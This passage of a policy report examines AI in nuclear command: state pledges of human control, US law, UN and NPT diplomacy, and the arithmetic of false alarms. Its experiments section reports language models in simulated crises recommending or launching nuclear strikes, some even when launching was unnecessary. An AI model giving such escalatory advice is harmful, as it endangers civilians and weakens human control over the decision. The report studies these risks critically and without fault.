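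It was unclear how far the five states' interpretations of "humans in the loop" overlapped. The United States said explicitly that humans would make the final decision however much it automated, and Britain and France also insisted on human intervention. China's official position was ambiguous, though scholars and some military officers expected AI to stay in a supporting role. Russia was the least transparent. The study's list of Russian uses of AI in nuclear command, which includes planning retaliation and possibly transmitting launch orders semi-automatically, comes entirely from analysts rather than official sources.

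France was officially silent on AI in its nuclear forces partly because French experts considered the technology too immature to include in doctrine. The French debate on deterrence was also conservative, so even raising the subject could look like a departure from policy.

Nuclear doctrine also affects what a state might want AI to do. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so it would mainly need AI to detect an attack and make sure it could retaliate. The other four do not rule out first use and might also want AI to give faster advice during a conventional war. Pledges with the same wording on human control could therefore apply to quite different systems.

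The project ran two tabletop exercises in which participants managed a crisis while believing that an adversary had added AI to its nuclear command. Many preferred traditional systems to AI for early warning and data analysis. They accepted AI advice more readily when it matched what they already believed, and younger participants tended to trust it more. Exercises like these produce impressions rather than measurements, but the readier acceptance of advice that fits existing beliefs is worrying for any pledge that relies on a human check, because a leader who already expects an attack may be the least likely to question software that reports one.

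The study predates the Biden–Xi statement and Russia's 2026 report. They added promises that were missing in 2023 but did not explain how China or Russia interprets human control.

### What binds in American law

Congress put a version of the principle into section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which made it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the requirement for "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. A positive action is something a person has to do, so a launch that went ahead unless an officer cancelled it would violate the policy, as would the dead hand that Lowther and McGiffin proposed.

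But section 1638 covers the execution of a decision and not the information behind it, so the unchecked warning would not violate it. The section also states a policy rather than a prohibition, using "should" instead of "shall not". Its advantage over the Nuclear Posture Review is that a president cannot repeal it alone.

Senator Edward Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2023. It would have been stronger than a pledge because it would have barred federal spending on using an autonomous weapons system to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select targets for one, without "meaningful human control". The bill defined that phrase as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, location and manner of use. The bill shows that legislators can define a term Russia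 calls undefined, although its definition would not have covered warning software. Neither chamber passed the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

A government can also bind itself in international law through a public statement, if it intends to. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had done so by announcing that it would end its atmospheric nuclear tests. In its 2025 report, France describes the public assurances it gave to states without nuclear weapons in 1995 as legally binding. No nuclear-armed state is known to have described its pledge of human control this way.

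### No definitions, no checks and no talks

None of the pledges defines "control", "involvement" or "critical". This is already a practical problem in the United States. The commander of American nuclear forces, quoted by Kimball, told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission and helped it interpret large streams of data. The government has not disclosed which of these uses are "critical to informing" a president, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is keeping its promise.

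Saltini and Pan point out that even if every nuclear-armed state committed to human control, there would be no simple way to verify those commitments.

Their more fundamental objection is that a state could keep the pledge and still have a dangerous system. They borrow a method from the regulation of nuclear power plants, the event tree, which follows an initial fault through each safeguard that might stop it and multiplies the probabilities of failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software reports a false attack once in ten years, a backup system catches 99 of every 100 errors, and human operators catch nine in ten of the rest. A false warning would then reach the president about once in 10,000 years. If the operators always trusted the software, it would happen about once in 1,000 years, even with the same number of people in the loop. The real danger could be greater, because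 the backup and the operators might rely on the same faulty data.

Saltini and Pan therefore propose that states agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, though they concede that nobody may be able to calculate it with confidence. They are still right that a pledge guarantees only that a human check exists. The exercises in Saltini's earlier study suggest that the quality of that check could vary a great deal.

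The 2026 NPT Review Conference in New York gave governments a chance to combine their separate statements into one. An early draft of the outcome document called for human control over nuclear weapons at all times. According to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*, many delegations supported this, and several also wanted the text to require effective human control over decisions to use the weapons.

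The wording disappeared in the last days. In *One Day To Go*, Elbahtimy (2026) found that the draft of 21 May had replaced it with a general reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies. In *The Bomb Wins Again*, Rauf (2026) instead dates the removal to the final version a day later and writes that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command. *Messages from Moscow* had expressed hope that Russia's national report meant Russia would now accept such language. Russia was evidently willing to describe its own practice but not to let other states hold it to a shared text.

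The document would have failed even if states had agreed on that paragraph. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference ended on 22 May without consensus, largely because the United States and Iran could not agree on a sentence about Iran. It also describes how the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments on their arsenals from the draft.

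Those five states have their own forum, the P5 process, where they could discuss what human control means in practice. In spring 2026, Liang and Flatoff (2026), in *Diplomats Prepare for Difficult Nonproliferation Treaty Conference*, saw no signs of progress there. France, which was due to take over the chair that summer, told the closing session in May that the five had committed to a substantive dialogue on reducing strategic risks. In July, Kimball said that the major nuclear powers had still not held sustained talks on how each planned to keep a human in the loop.

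## Experiments on machine advice and automatic launch

Several of the pledges of human control would let a president act on a warning or recommendation that came straight from software. Researchers have studied what language models recommend in a nuclear crisis and how people treat a machine's advice. Others have asked whether a government could gain anything by automating the launch. None of this research used a real nuclear command system.

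### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first such experiments. In each game, eight imaginary countries, all played by copies of the same language model, went through fourteen simulated days of diplomacy and conflict. Every day each country picked from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The team ran ten games with each of five models in each of three scenarios: one peaceful, one that began with an invasion and one that began with a cyberattack.

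GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, nuclear strikes made up between 0.13% and 0.21% of all actions. Because the countries took hundreds of actions per game, GPT-3.5 still averaged 1.2 nuclear actions per game, even in the peaceful scenario. GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions and once gave the reason, "We have it! Let's use it." All these models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues presented the work only as a proof of concept. They had also given some countries opposing goals, which made conflict likely from the start.

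In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns.

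Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. This figure may overstate how often a model fired a weapon, because it counts every game that reached or passed a certain step on the ladder, and two of the higher steps are threats against an opponent's cities. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step, and a random "accident" built into the game turned it into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

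The rules largely explain this. Whichever side chose the more forceful action gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game, so a model that made concessions was usually moving towards defeat. The most serious nuclear threats counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. One scenario's briefing stated that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction".

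In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 typically escalated no further than the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons, and it lost all four games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it typically escalated to the brink of all-out war, and it won six of eight. Payne attributes the change to time pressure but acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios. Two of the four deadline scenarios also described the model's country or government as facing destruction, which may have mattered as much as the deadline.

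Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, designed a game in which launching always wins. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move against an opponent that could not retaliate. The prompt told them their leaders expected to win and never mentioned civilians. In one version, the country was certain to win without launching, but GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still launched in all thirty English-language trials, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

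Small changes in the instructions had large effects on some models. In the same version of the game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English trials and in none of the Japanese ones. When Touchent added a line to the English prompt telling the model to reason in English, the rate rose to 93%. With a line telling it to reason in Japanese instead, the rate was 37%. An official who added such a line would have no reason to expect it to change the advice.

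*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, asked eight models to recommend a course of action rather than play a game. Specialists in international relations wrote its 151 scenarios. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models advised real nuclear-armed states and chose among five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. The team asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to the crisis questions and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

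All three of the 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen's team. In Payne's tournament, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. It launched in all of Touchent's English trials. Because the model was the same, the differences between these rates mostly reflect the scenarios, and none of the rates can be treated as the probability that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war.

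### Inconsistent advice

Inconsistency may be a bigger problem than average aggression for a president who relies on such a model. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42%. A staff officer who ran the program once would not know that a second run might have given different advice.

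The advice also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10% when they advised the United States. This difference may reflect the states' different nuclear doctrines, which a good adviser would take into account, rather than bias. When the scenario mentioned a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike, the rate rose significantly for three of the eight models, by four to eight percentage points.

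The study has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether a group of generals would have agreed with each other more often. Its multiple-choice format also left out steps a sensible adviser might take first, such as asking for more information or consulting an ally. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that included no nuclear options. The models' choices could be more aggressive than the experts'.

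Some of the inconsistency comes from "temperature", a setting that users can change. Jensen's team ran the models at a temperature of 1, which makes their answers more varied by letting them pick less likely words. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful scenario from Rivera's experiment with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to almost zero, the average escalation score fell by 48%. Adding a short instruction to consider de-escalation reduced the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear actions.

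Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their experiment is too narrow to support that. They used one model and ran ten games per setting, nuclear actions were already rare, and they did not measure whether the calmer countries still achieved their aims. If fifty words can make a model more cautious, other wording could presumably make it more aggressive. The experiment does show that the prompt and settings affect the advice as much as the choice of model can. A government that tested a model and then let each command write its own prompts would therefore not know what advice the model would give in use.

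### How people treat a machine's advice

The main worry about keeping a human in the loop is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, because a bad recommendation does harm only if somebody follows it. Too little trust, known as algorithm aversion, can also do harm if an officer ignores a correct warning.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether 9,000 adults in nine countries trusted an algorithm too much or too little. Participants had to identify aircraft in ten hypothetical scenarios, five easier and five harder. The algorithm's advice could be right or wrong, and could come with high or low confidence. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this bias levelled off among people who knew the most. Many presidents and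 prime ministers probably know a little about AI, so they may be prone to trusting it too much.

Professional training seems to reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public and found that the military group had better-calibrated views of AI and was less prone to automation bias. The study calls this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. It also warns that senior commanders, as well as individual operators, can be a source of danger, because they may decide to rely on a flawed system. Even a well-trained officer can do little about that decision if procedure requires everyone to act on the system's output.

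Thirty specialists from government, universities and think tanks discussed the same problem at a Federation of American Scientists workshop in Washington in February 2025. They presented no new evidence, but their opinions were more pessimistic. They cited research in which people followed a machine's instructions despite obvious reasons not to, and they worried that officers would lose skills they no longer practised. Some expected older politicians to distrust AI, while others said that leaders often accept it more readily than their staff do.

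The workshop's participants knew of no American guidance or metrics for judging a proposal to add AI to nuclear command, or for comparing it with a change that needs no AI. For example, a change in doctrine could give leaders more time to decide, a benefit that supporters of AI often promise. Some participants thought AI might even reduce that time by encouraging faster decisions.

Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a series of war games that examined what happens when leaders cannot trust their nuclear command system. The players were military officers, officials and academics from around the world. Some groups received a cyber weapon that could exploit a weakness in their opponent's nuclear command. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that in one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with this weapon launched a nuclear attack. Schneider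 and her colleagues also concluded that weaknesses in a state's own system encourage its leaders to delegate launch authority in advance or to automate it. They treated this as a secondary finding, but the same fear of losing command lay behind Perimeter.

### Does automation make a threat more believable?

A government might also automate launch to frighten an opponent. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car has an advantage, because only the other driver can now prevent a crash. Similarly, an opponent may not believe a leader's threat to start a nuclear war if carrying it out would be suicidal, but a machine would carry it out regardless.

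Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on British respondents with a story set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Respondents first read a vague version of the warning, then one in which Vladimir Putin explicitly threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon. In some versions Putin keeps the final decision, while in others an AI system will launch automatically if it detects the NATO attack.

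The first study, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public. Those who read about the automatic system put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat (20%, compared with 10.9% of the other group). But the text stressed that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, which may have exaggerated the difference. A second study of about 1,060 people left out that phrase. The automatic threat still seemed more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

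The third study, in October 2024, put both versions to 117 members of Parliament. They thought a Russian strike about equally likely with the automatic system (39.1%) and without it (38.5%), but were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying the automatic threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The study did not test either explanation.

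This is evidence of a motive to automate, but a fairly weak one. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, whereas the target in a real crisis might suspect a bluff. The threat also has drawbacks for the state that makes it. Explicit nuclear threats increased public support for military spending, and the public thought an accidental launch more likely with the automatic system. A leader who wants this advantage also has to make the system public. The Soviet Union never announced Perimeter, so it probably did not build the system for coercion.

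Still, the finding is a reason not to rely too heavily on voluntary pledges. If an automatic system can make some politicians back down, a leader will be most tempted to break a promise of human control during a confrontation, when other states most need the leader to keep it.

### How much an alarm proves

Warning systems look for an event that almost never happens, so even a very good sensor will produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 10 million, and a sensor detects a real attack 99% of the time but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000. Over 10 million days, there would be about one real attack and 100 false alarms. Only about 1% of alarms would therefore be real.

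Two independent sensors of this quality, however, would both give false alarms on the same day only once in 10 billion days, so when both report an attack, the alarm is real more than 99% of the time. Requiring both to agree lowers the chance of detecting a real attack from 99% to about 98%.

The improvement depends on the two sensors producing false alarms independently. If the second sensor repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms, it will confirm 10 of the 100. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real then falls to about 9%.

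| How often the second sensor repeats a false alarm | Confirmed false alarms in 10 million days | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Only by coincidence (1 in 100,000) | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 9% |
| Always | 100 | 1% |

A radar and an infrared satellite are unlikely to fail for the same physical reason, but they can fail together if their data pass through the same faulty equipment, as happened with the NORAD chip in 1980. AI can also make them fail together if one model interprets both data streams, or if two models trained on the same simulated attacks misread the same unusual event. Using a second copy of a model to check the first adds very little, because the copy is likely to repeat any error that comes from its training.

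Better software can make a confirmed alarm less trustworthy if it causes sensors to err together. Suppose AI cuts each sensor's false alarms by a factor of ten, but the sensors now share a model and make one in ten of their remaining errors together. There would be one confirmed false alarm in 10 million days, and a confirmed alarm would be real about half the time. With the older sensors, which erred independently, it would be real 99.9% of the time. Testing each sensor separately would show the tenfold improvement but miss the shared errors.

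A program's advice can also lose its independence when its users select the data it receives. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a Soviet computer program called VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its users gave it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. The output then looked like separate evidence for that belief and contributed to the Soviet war scare of 1983.

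Nobody knows the most important number in the calculation, the chance of an attack on a given day. If it is 1 in 1,000, as someone might reasonably fear in a severe crisis, there is a 99% chance that a single alarm is real, and officers would be right to take it much more seriously than on a quiet day. But that estimate is a judgement about the enemy's intentions, and if it is too high, a false alarm will look almost certain to be real.

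### The case for AI in early warning

The same arithmetic supports some uses of AI. With a single sensor, cutting false alarms by a factor of ten would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 1% to 9%. Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the arguments for AI in early warning. Supporters expect it to reduce missed attacks as well, because it can process far more data than people can under time pressure. They also suggest using it to search a state's own command system for weaknesses.

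People make mistakes too, such as letting test data into the live American warning system in 1979. A program that continuously compared the display with the raw sensor data might have caught that mistake within seconds.

Such a program would be an additional check, provided that it used its own data. A program that replaced the officers' checks could make the system less reliable even if it made fewer mistakes than they did. The case for AI is therefore stronger when it is used to check an alarm than when it is the only source of one. The experiments do not test this distinction, because the models in them mostly have to choose an action rather than assess a warning.

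### The limits of experiments

Players in a war game know that nobody will die if they choose badly. They may take risks that they would refuse in reality, or stay calm when a real leader would panic. A language model may respond differently to a prompt that describes a board game than to a staff officer's request for options. Researchers can't check the results from either human players or language models against a real case, because no state has used nuclear weapons in a crisis with another nuclear-armed state.

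The models in these studies also differ from those a military would use. Governments can add classified data, their own instructions and further training, and newer models have already replaced those that Payne and Jensen tested. Results from public models can identify problems worth looking for, but they cannot establish whether a secret system has them.

Even with full access, engineers could not run a sensor for long enough to show that it is sufficiently reliable. To be 95% confident that it gives a false alarm on fewer than 1 day in 100,000, they would need to observe about 300,000 days without one, which is more than 800 years. They can simulate those days much faster, but the simulation will include only the kinds of error its designers thought of.

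Shared errors are even harder to measure. To rule out that a second sensor repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms, engineers would have to observe about thirty false alarms without a single repetition, which would take more than 8,000 years at the rate assumed above. Before switching the system on, however, they can trace which data, software and networks the two sensors share.

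## The 2025 General Assembly resolution and the states that opposed it

No international rule requires a government to check for shared faults before it adds AI to its warning system. The UN General Assembly first addressed AI in nuclear command on 1 December 2025, when it adopted resolution 80/23 and demanded human control over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it, including Britain, France and the United States, which had already promised human control themselves.

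### What the Assembly asked for

Mexico proposed the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In the preamble, the Assembly reaffirms that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can absolutely guarantee that nobody uses them, and that reducing nuclear risks is no substitute for disarmament.

The preamble then says that AI could weaken human control, distort what leaders know and shorten the time they have to respond, particularly when they decide whether to launch. It adds that malfunctions, intrusions and biased training data could lead a model to produce "hallucinations" or other misleading outputs, which could end in an accidental or unauthorised nuclear attack. It also mentions benefits of AI, but mainly for disarmament, such as better verification. It does not mention that AI might catch false alarms, which is probably the best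 argument for using it in NC3.

The resolution's main demand, in paragraph 1, is that "human control and oversight" continue over NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. "Demands" is a strong word for the General Assembly to use, but its disarmament resolutions are only recommendations, so the paragraph is not binding.

This demand is broader than most of the national pledges. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the Western formula covers actions "critical to" informing and executing that decision. The Assembly wants control over the systems themselves, whether or not they contain AI and however minor their role. Read literally, paragraph 1 covers even software that reroutes messages around a damaged relay, and no operator could usefully approve each rerouting. A government could reply that it oversees such software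 by testing and monitoring it, but it could say the same about software that assesses whether an attack is under way.

In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies on NC3 systems that use AI. The policies should state that these systems will remain under human control and oversight and will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The policies should also "operationalize" this commitment, which presumably means explaining how it works in practice. States should report to "relevant forums" on their measures, but only voluntarily and without prejudice to national security.

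"Operationalizing" may be the resolution's most demanding requirement. Even Britain, France and the United States might have to publish more to satisfy paragraph 2, because their pledges lack detail on how they work in practice.

In paragraph 3, the Assembly stresses an urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures (steps such as notifications or hotlines that reduce mistrust without limiting weapons). It leaves this work to existing disarmament bodies and meetings of treaty parties, and does not create a new group, set a deadline or call for a treaty. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

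### What the resolution leaves undefined

The resolution does not define any of its main terms. Paragraph 1 applies to the software that puts a warning of attack on a president's screen before any officer has checked it if early warning is part of NC3, as it is in the United States, but the resolution never mentions early warning. "Oversight" is also vague. It could mean an officer who checks every warning, or an inspector who audits the software once a year.

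The phrase "autonomously initiate decisions" clearly rules out AI that orders a launch by itself. It could also cover AI that gives a false warning, since without the warning the president would have nothing to decide. Paragraph 2 would then forbid AI from alerting a leader directly. Governments would probably prefer the narrower reading, which allows warnings that no person has checked. Paragraph 2 also applies only to systems that use AI, so an automatic trigger with a few fixed rules would fall only under the general demand in paragraph 1.

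Paragraph 2 uses the NPT's term "nuclear-weapon States", so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could say that its request to publish a policy is not addressed to them. They would find this harder to say about paragraph 1, which does not name any group of states.

The resolution mostly does not cover uncrewed delivery vehicles. On 3 November 2025, the American delegate complained that Russia had tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and the Poseidon torpedo while the disarmament committee was in session. The software that steers a torpedo towards its target is not part of NC3 as the term is usually used, so Russia could follow the resolution in full and still deploy both weapons.

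### The two votes

The Assembly's First Committee, where all member states vote on disarmament texts before they go to the full Assembly, approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives the date as 6 November, which cannot be right because an automatic transcript from the United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), shows delegates already explaining their votes on 3 November.

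Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* lists the eight opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Central African Republic joined them in the full Assembly, where the resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

On the same day, the Assembly also voted on resolution 80/58, about military AI in general, and resolution 80/57, about LAWS. The table compares the nuclear-armed states' votes on all three resolutions, using the United Nations' summary *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. For 80/23, the summary lists only the opponents. For the other two, it also lists abstentions, so a nuclear-armed state missing from both lists either voted in favour or did not vote.

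| State | AI in nuclear command (80/23): 118–9–44 | Military AI (80/58): 167–5–5 | LAWS (80/57): 164–6–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Against | Against | Against |
| France | Against | In favour or did not vote | In favour or did not vote |
| United Kingdom | Against | In favour or did not vote | In favour or did not vote |
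| India | Abstained in committee; not against in the Assembly | In favour or did not vote | In favour or did not vote |
| China | Not against | In favour or did not vote | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Not against | In favour or did not vote | In favour or did not vote |

A general dislike of UN discussions on military AI cannot explain the British and French votes, because both countries opposed only the nuclear text. It may partly explain the American vote. The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against its successor, resolution 80/58, in 2025. According to Klare, the American delegation warned that resolution 80/58 could lead to a "global governance regime" with "centralized control over a critical technology". The warning was not about the nuclear text, but a government with that fear is unlikely to welcome a demand about its nuclear forces.

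The totals suggest that governments disagreed more about nuclear weapons than about AI. The two broader AI texts each received more than 160 votes. Mexico's Resolution 80/23 received 118, almost the same as the 119 for that day's resolution supporting the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). These two resolutions did not have exactly the same supporters. Switzerland, for example, abstained on the TPNW text in committee but voted for Mexico's. Still, Mexico does not seem to have gained many votes beyond the usual supporters of nuclear disarmament.

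Nine states voted against Mexico's resolution 80/23, far fewer than the 45 that voted against the TPNW resolution. Japan voted against the TPNW text in committee but abstained on Mexico's. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), published by the Indian think tank ORF, finds that the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limits resolution 80/23.

### Why supporters of human control did not vote for it

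India abstained on Mexico's text, although it told the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, a position its foreign secretary largely repeated in Geneva three months later. It said that AI in NC3 is a very complex subject and that states do not yet share an understanding of the concepts involved. It also argued that AI could improve NC3 and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology.

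India is right that the concepts lack common understandings, but paragraph 3 calls for discussions to produce them. India's point about benefits is stronger, because nothing in the text encourages a government that wants to use AI to filter out false alarms.

Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, abstained for a similar reason. Its delegate said that a resolution should balance the risks of AI against the opportunities. He or she praised Mexico for consulting states with different views and revising the draft, and offered to continue discussing the subject. Japan relies on American nuclear forces for its defence, which may have made it reluctant to vote against the American position, though its delegate did not say so.

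Switzerland voted in favour but made some of the most specific criticisms. It said the text did not address what is special about human control in the nuclear field, did not set out concretely how the follow-up should work, and should have covered more fully how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

In a separate vote, Switzerland abstained on the preamble's paragraph about technical faults. It argued that "malfunction, exploitation and intrusion" are general digital risks, and that the wording might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause nuclear incidents. NORAD's false warnings in 1980 support the first objection, because they came from a faulty chip and had nothing to do with AI. The second objection is also reasonable, because a model's error can cause a launch only if a person acts on it or if someone has connected the model to the weapons. A useful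 rule would have to cover both cases.

Mexico changed the draft before the vote to answer criticism, but did not win over Britain, France or the United States. Switzerland thought the changes had made the text more focused and balanced. Egypt, which also voted in favour, regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition on disarmament and that the nuclear-weapon states had "still elected to turn their back". Egypt and Zimbabwe both objected to the word "possible" in the title, saying that the risks were real.

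France delivered a joint explanation for those three countries on 31 October. Three days later, the American delegate described it as covering "a number of other resolutions" on nuclear weapons, but did not discuss Mexico's text separately. The three countries may have opposed the resolution partly because of its disarmament language. At the 2026 NPT Review Conference, France and Russia objected to wording that added urgency to disarmament. They said it would "disconnect disarmament efforts from the strategic context", according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*.

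But that cannot be the whole explanation, because a Japanese resolution adopted the same day as Mexico's also used the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and none of the three voted against it. The United States abstained on it in committee, citing disagreements over gender and development goals, but said it supported the resolution's gradual approach to disarmament.

Mexico's text differs from the Western pledge mainly in what it would require of their command systems. The pledge lets each government decide which actions are "critical", while paragraph 1 of Mexico's text covers all of NC3 and paragraph 2 calls for states to publish measures. A government could intend to keep humans in control and still not want other states to judge whether it was doing so. It could also reasonably fear that publishing details of its checks would help an enemy attack them. The national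 security qualification addresses this fear, but it also allows a state to publish almost nothing.

Russia's opposition was unsurprising because it had previously insisted that each government should choose its own means of human control. Israel and North Korea have made no known pledge that conflicts with their votes. On 3 November, Israel explained its positions on fissile material and nuclear testing but did not mention Mexico's text.

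### The talks of 2026

The discussion could continue under Resolution 80/58, in which the Assembly decided to hold informal exchanges in Geneva on the Secretary-General's report about military AI, including its opportunities and risks and proposals for new rules. Klare describes the plan as a three-day meeting, which the UN's disarmament office would summarise for the Assembly in the autumn. Delegates to the June 2026 exchange could share views but had no mandate to negotiate. The nuclear-armed states Britain, China, France, India and Pakistan had not opposed holding it, which made it a more promising occasion to discuss definitions than the vote on Mexico's text.

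The NPT Review Conference of April and May 2026 mattered more for nuclear command because it could have produced a text that all five nuclear-weapon states accepted. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, included human control in his first draft. After several states asked for stronger wording on AI, his next draft, circulated on 13 May, mentioned the risks of "emerging technologies, in particular artificial intelligence". The third draft called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control".

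*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports unusually broad support for some version of this language. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, endorsed it, as did Indonesia, Mexico, South Korea and Switzerland. Cambodia stressed that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Russia objected that the reference was unnecessary, and it was removed from the draft.

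Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as a bargaining chip for later negotiations. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they name only Russia as objecting. Britain, France and the United States had affirmed human control in their own statements and might have accepted a paragraph on it, especially one without the Assembly's request to publish how that control works. But once Russia had objected, no other government needed to reveal whether it would have done the same.

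The conference dropped other proposals along with the sentence on human control. Elbahtimy shows that an earlier draft had called for agreements on notifications and data exchange, and for keeping nuclear forces at the "lowest feasible levels of alert". The draft of 21 May asked the nuclear-weapon states only to "explore voluntary measures". Lower alert levels could have strengthened human control more than the dropped sentence, because they would give leaders more time to question a warning.

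Under a new proposal in the same draft, every nuclear-weapon state would have had to discuss its national report in a dedicated session at each review conference, and the UN's disarmament office would have circulated other states' questions in advance. This could have helped by letting delegates ask the United States what "informing and executing the President's decisions" covers, or Russia what it means by "decisive human involvement". But Viet saw that there was no consensus and never put the final document forward for adoption, so the proposal failed along with the rest.

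After the conference failed, supporters could still pursue the issue in the General Assembly. Paragraph 4 of the resolution had put AI in NC3 on the provisional agenda of the 81st session. This allows a debate, but a state must submit a new draft before there can be another vote. Iran had already said it hoped future versions of the text would include its proposals. The United States wanted fewer such votes and had asked sponsors in November 2025 to submit recurring nuclear resolutions only every two or three years.

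### The TPNW review conference

The TPNW's parties discussed AI in nuclear command at their first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. At a forum beforehand, Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, spoke about the risks of AI in nuclear weapons systems. *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026) reports a warning from the forum that AI could leave leaders with less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis.

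The conference adopted its declaration by consensus, along with nine decisions, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In the declaration, the 75 parties warn that nuclear weapons could become more dangerous if states build AI and other new technologies into their command networks and "early warning systems", and call on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control (Associated Press, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026).

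The declaration improves on resolution 80/23 in one respect by naming early warning, so a government could not easily argue that the parties' concern stops at the launch decision. But naming it does not settle how much human checking a warning needs.

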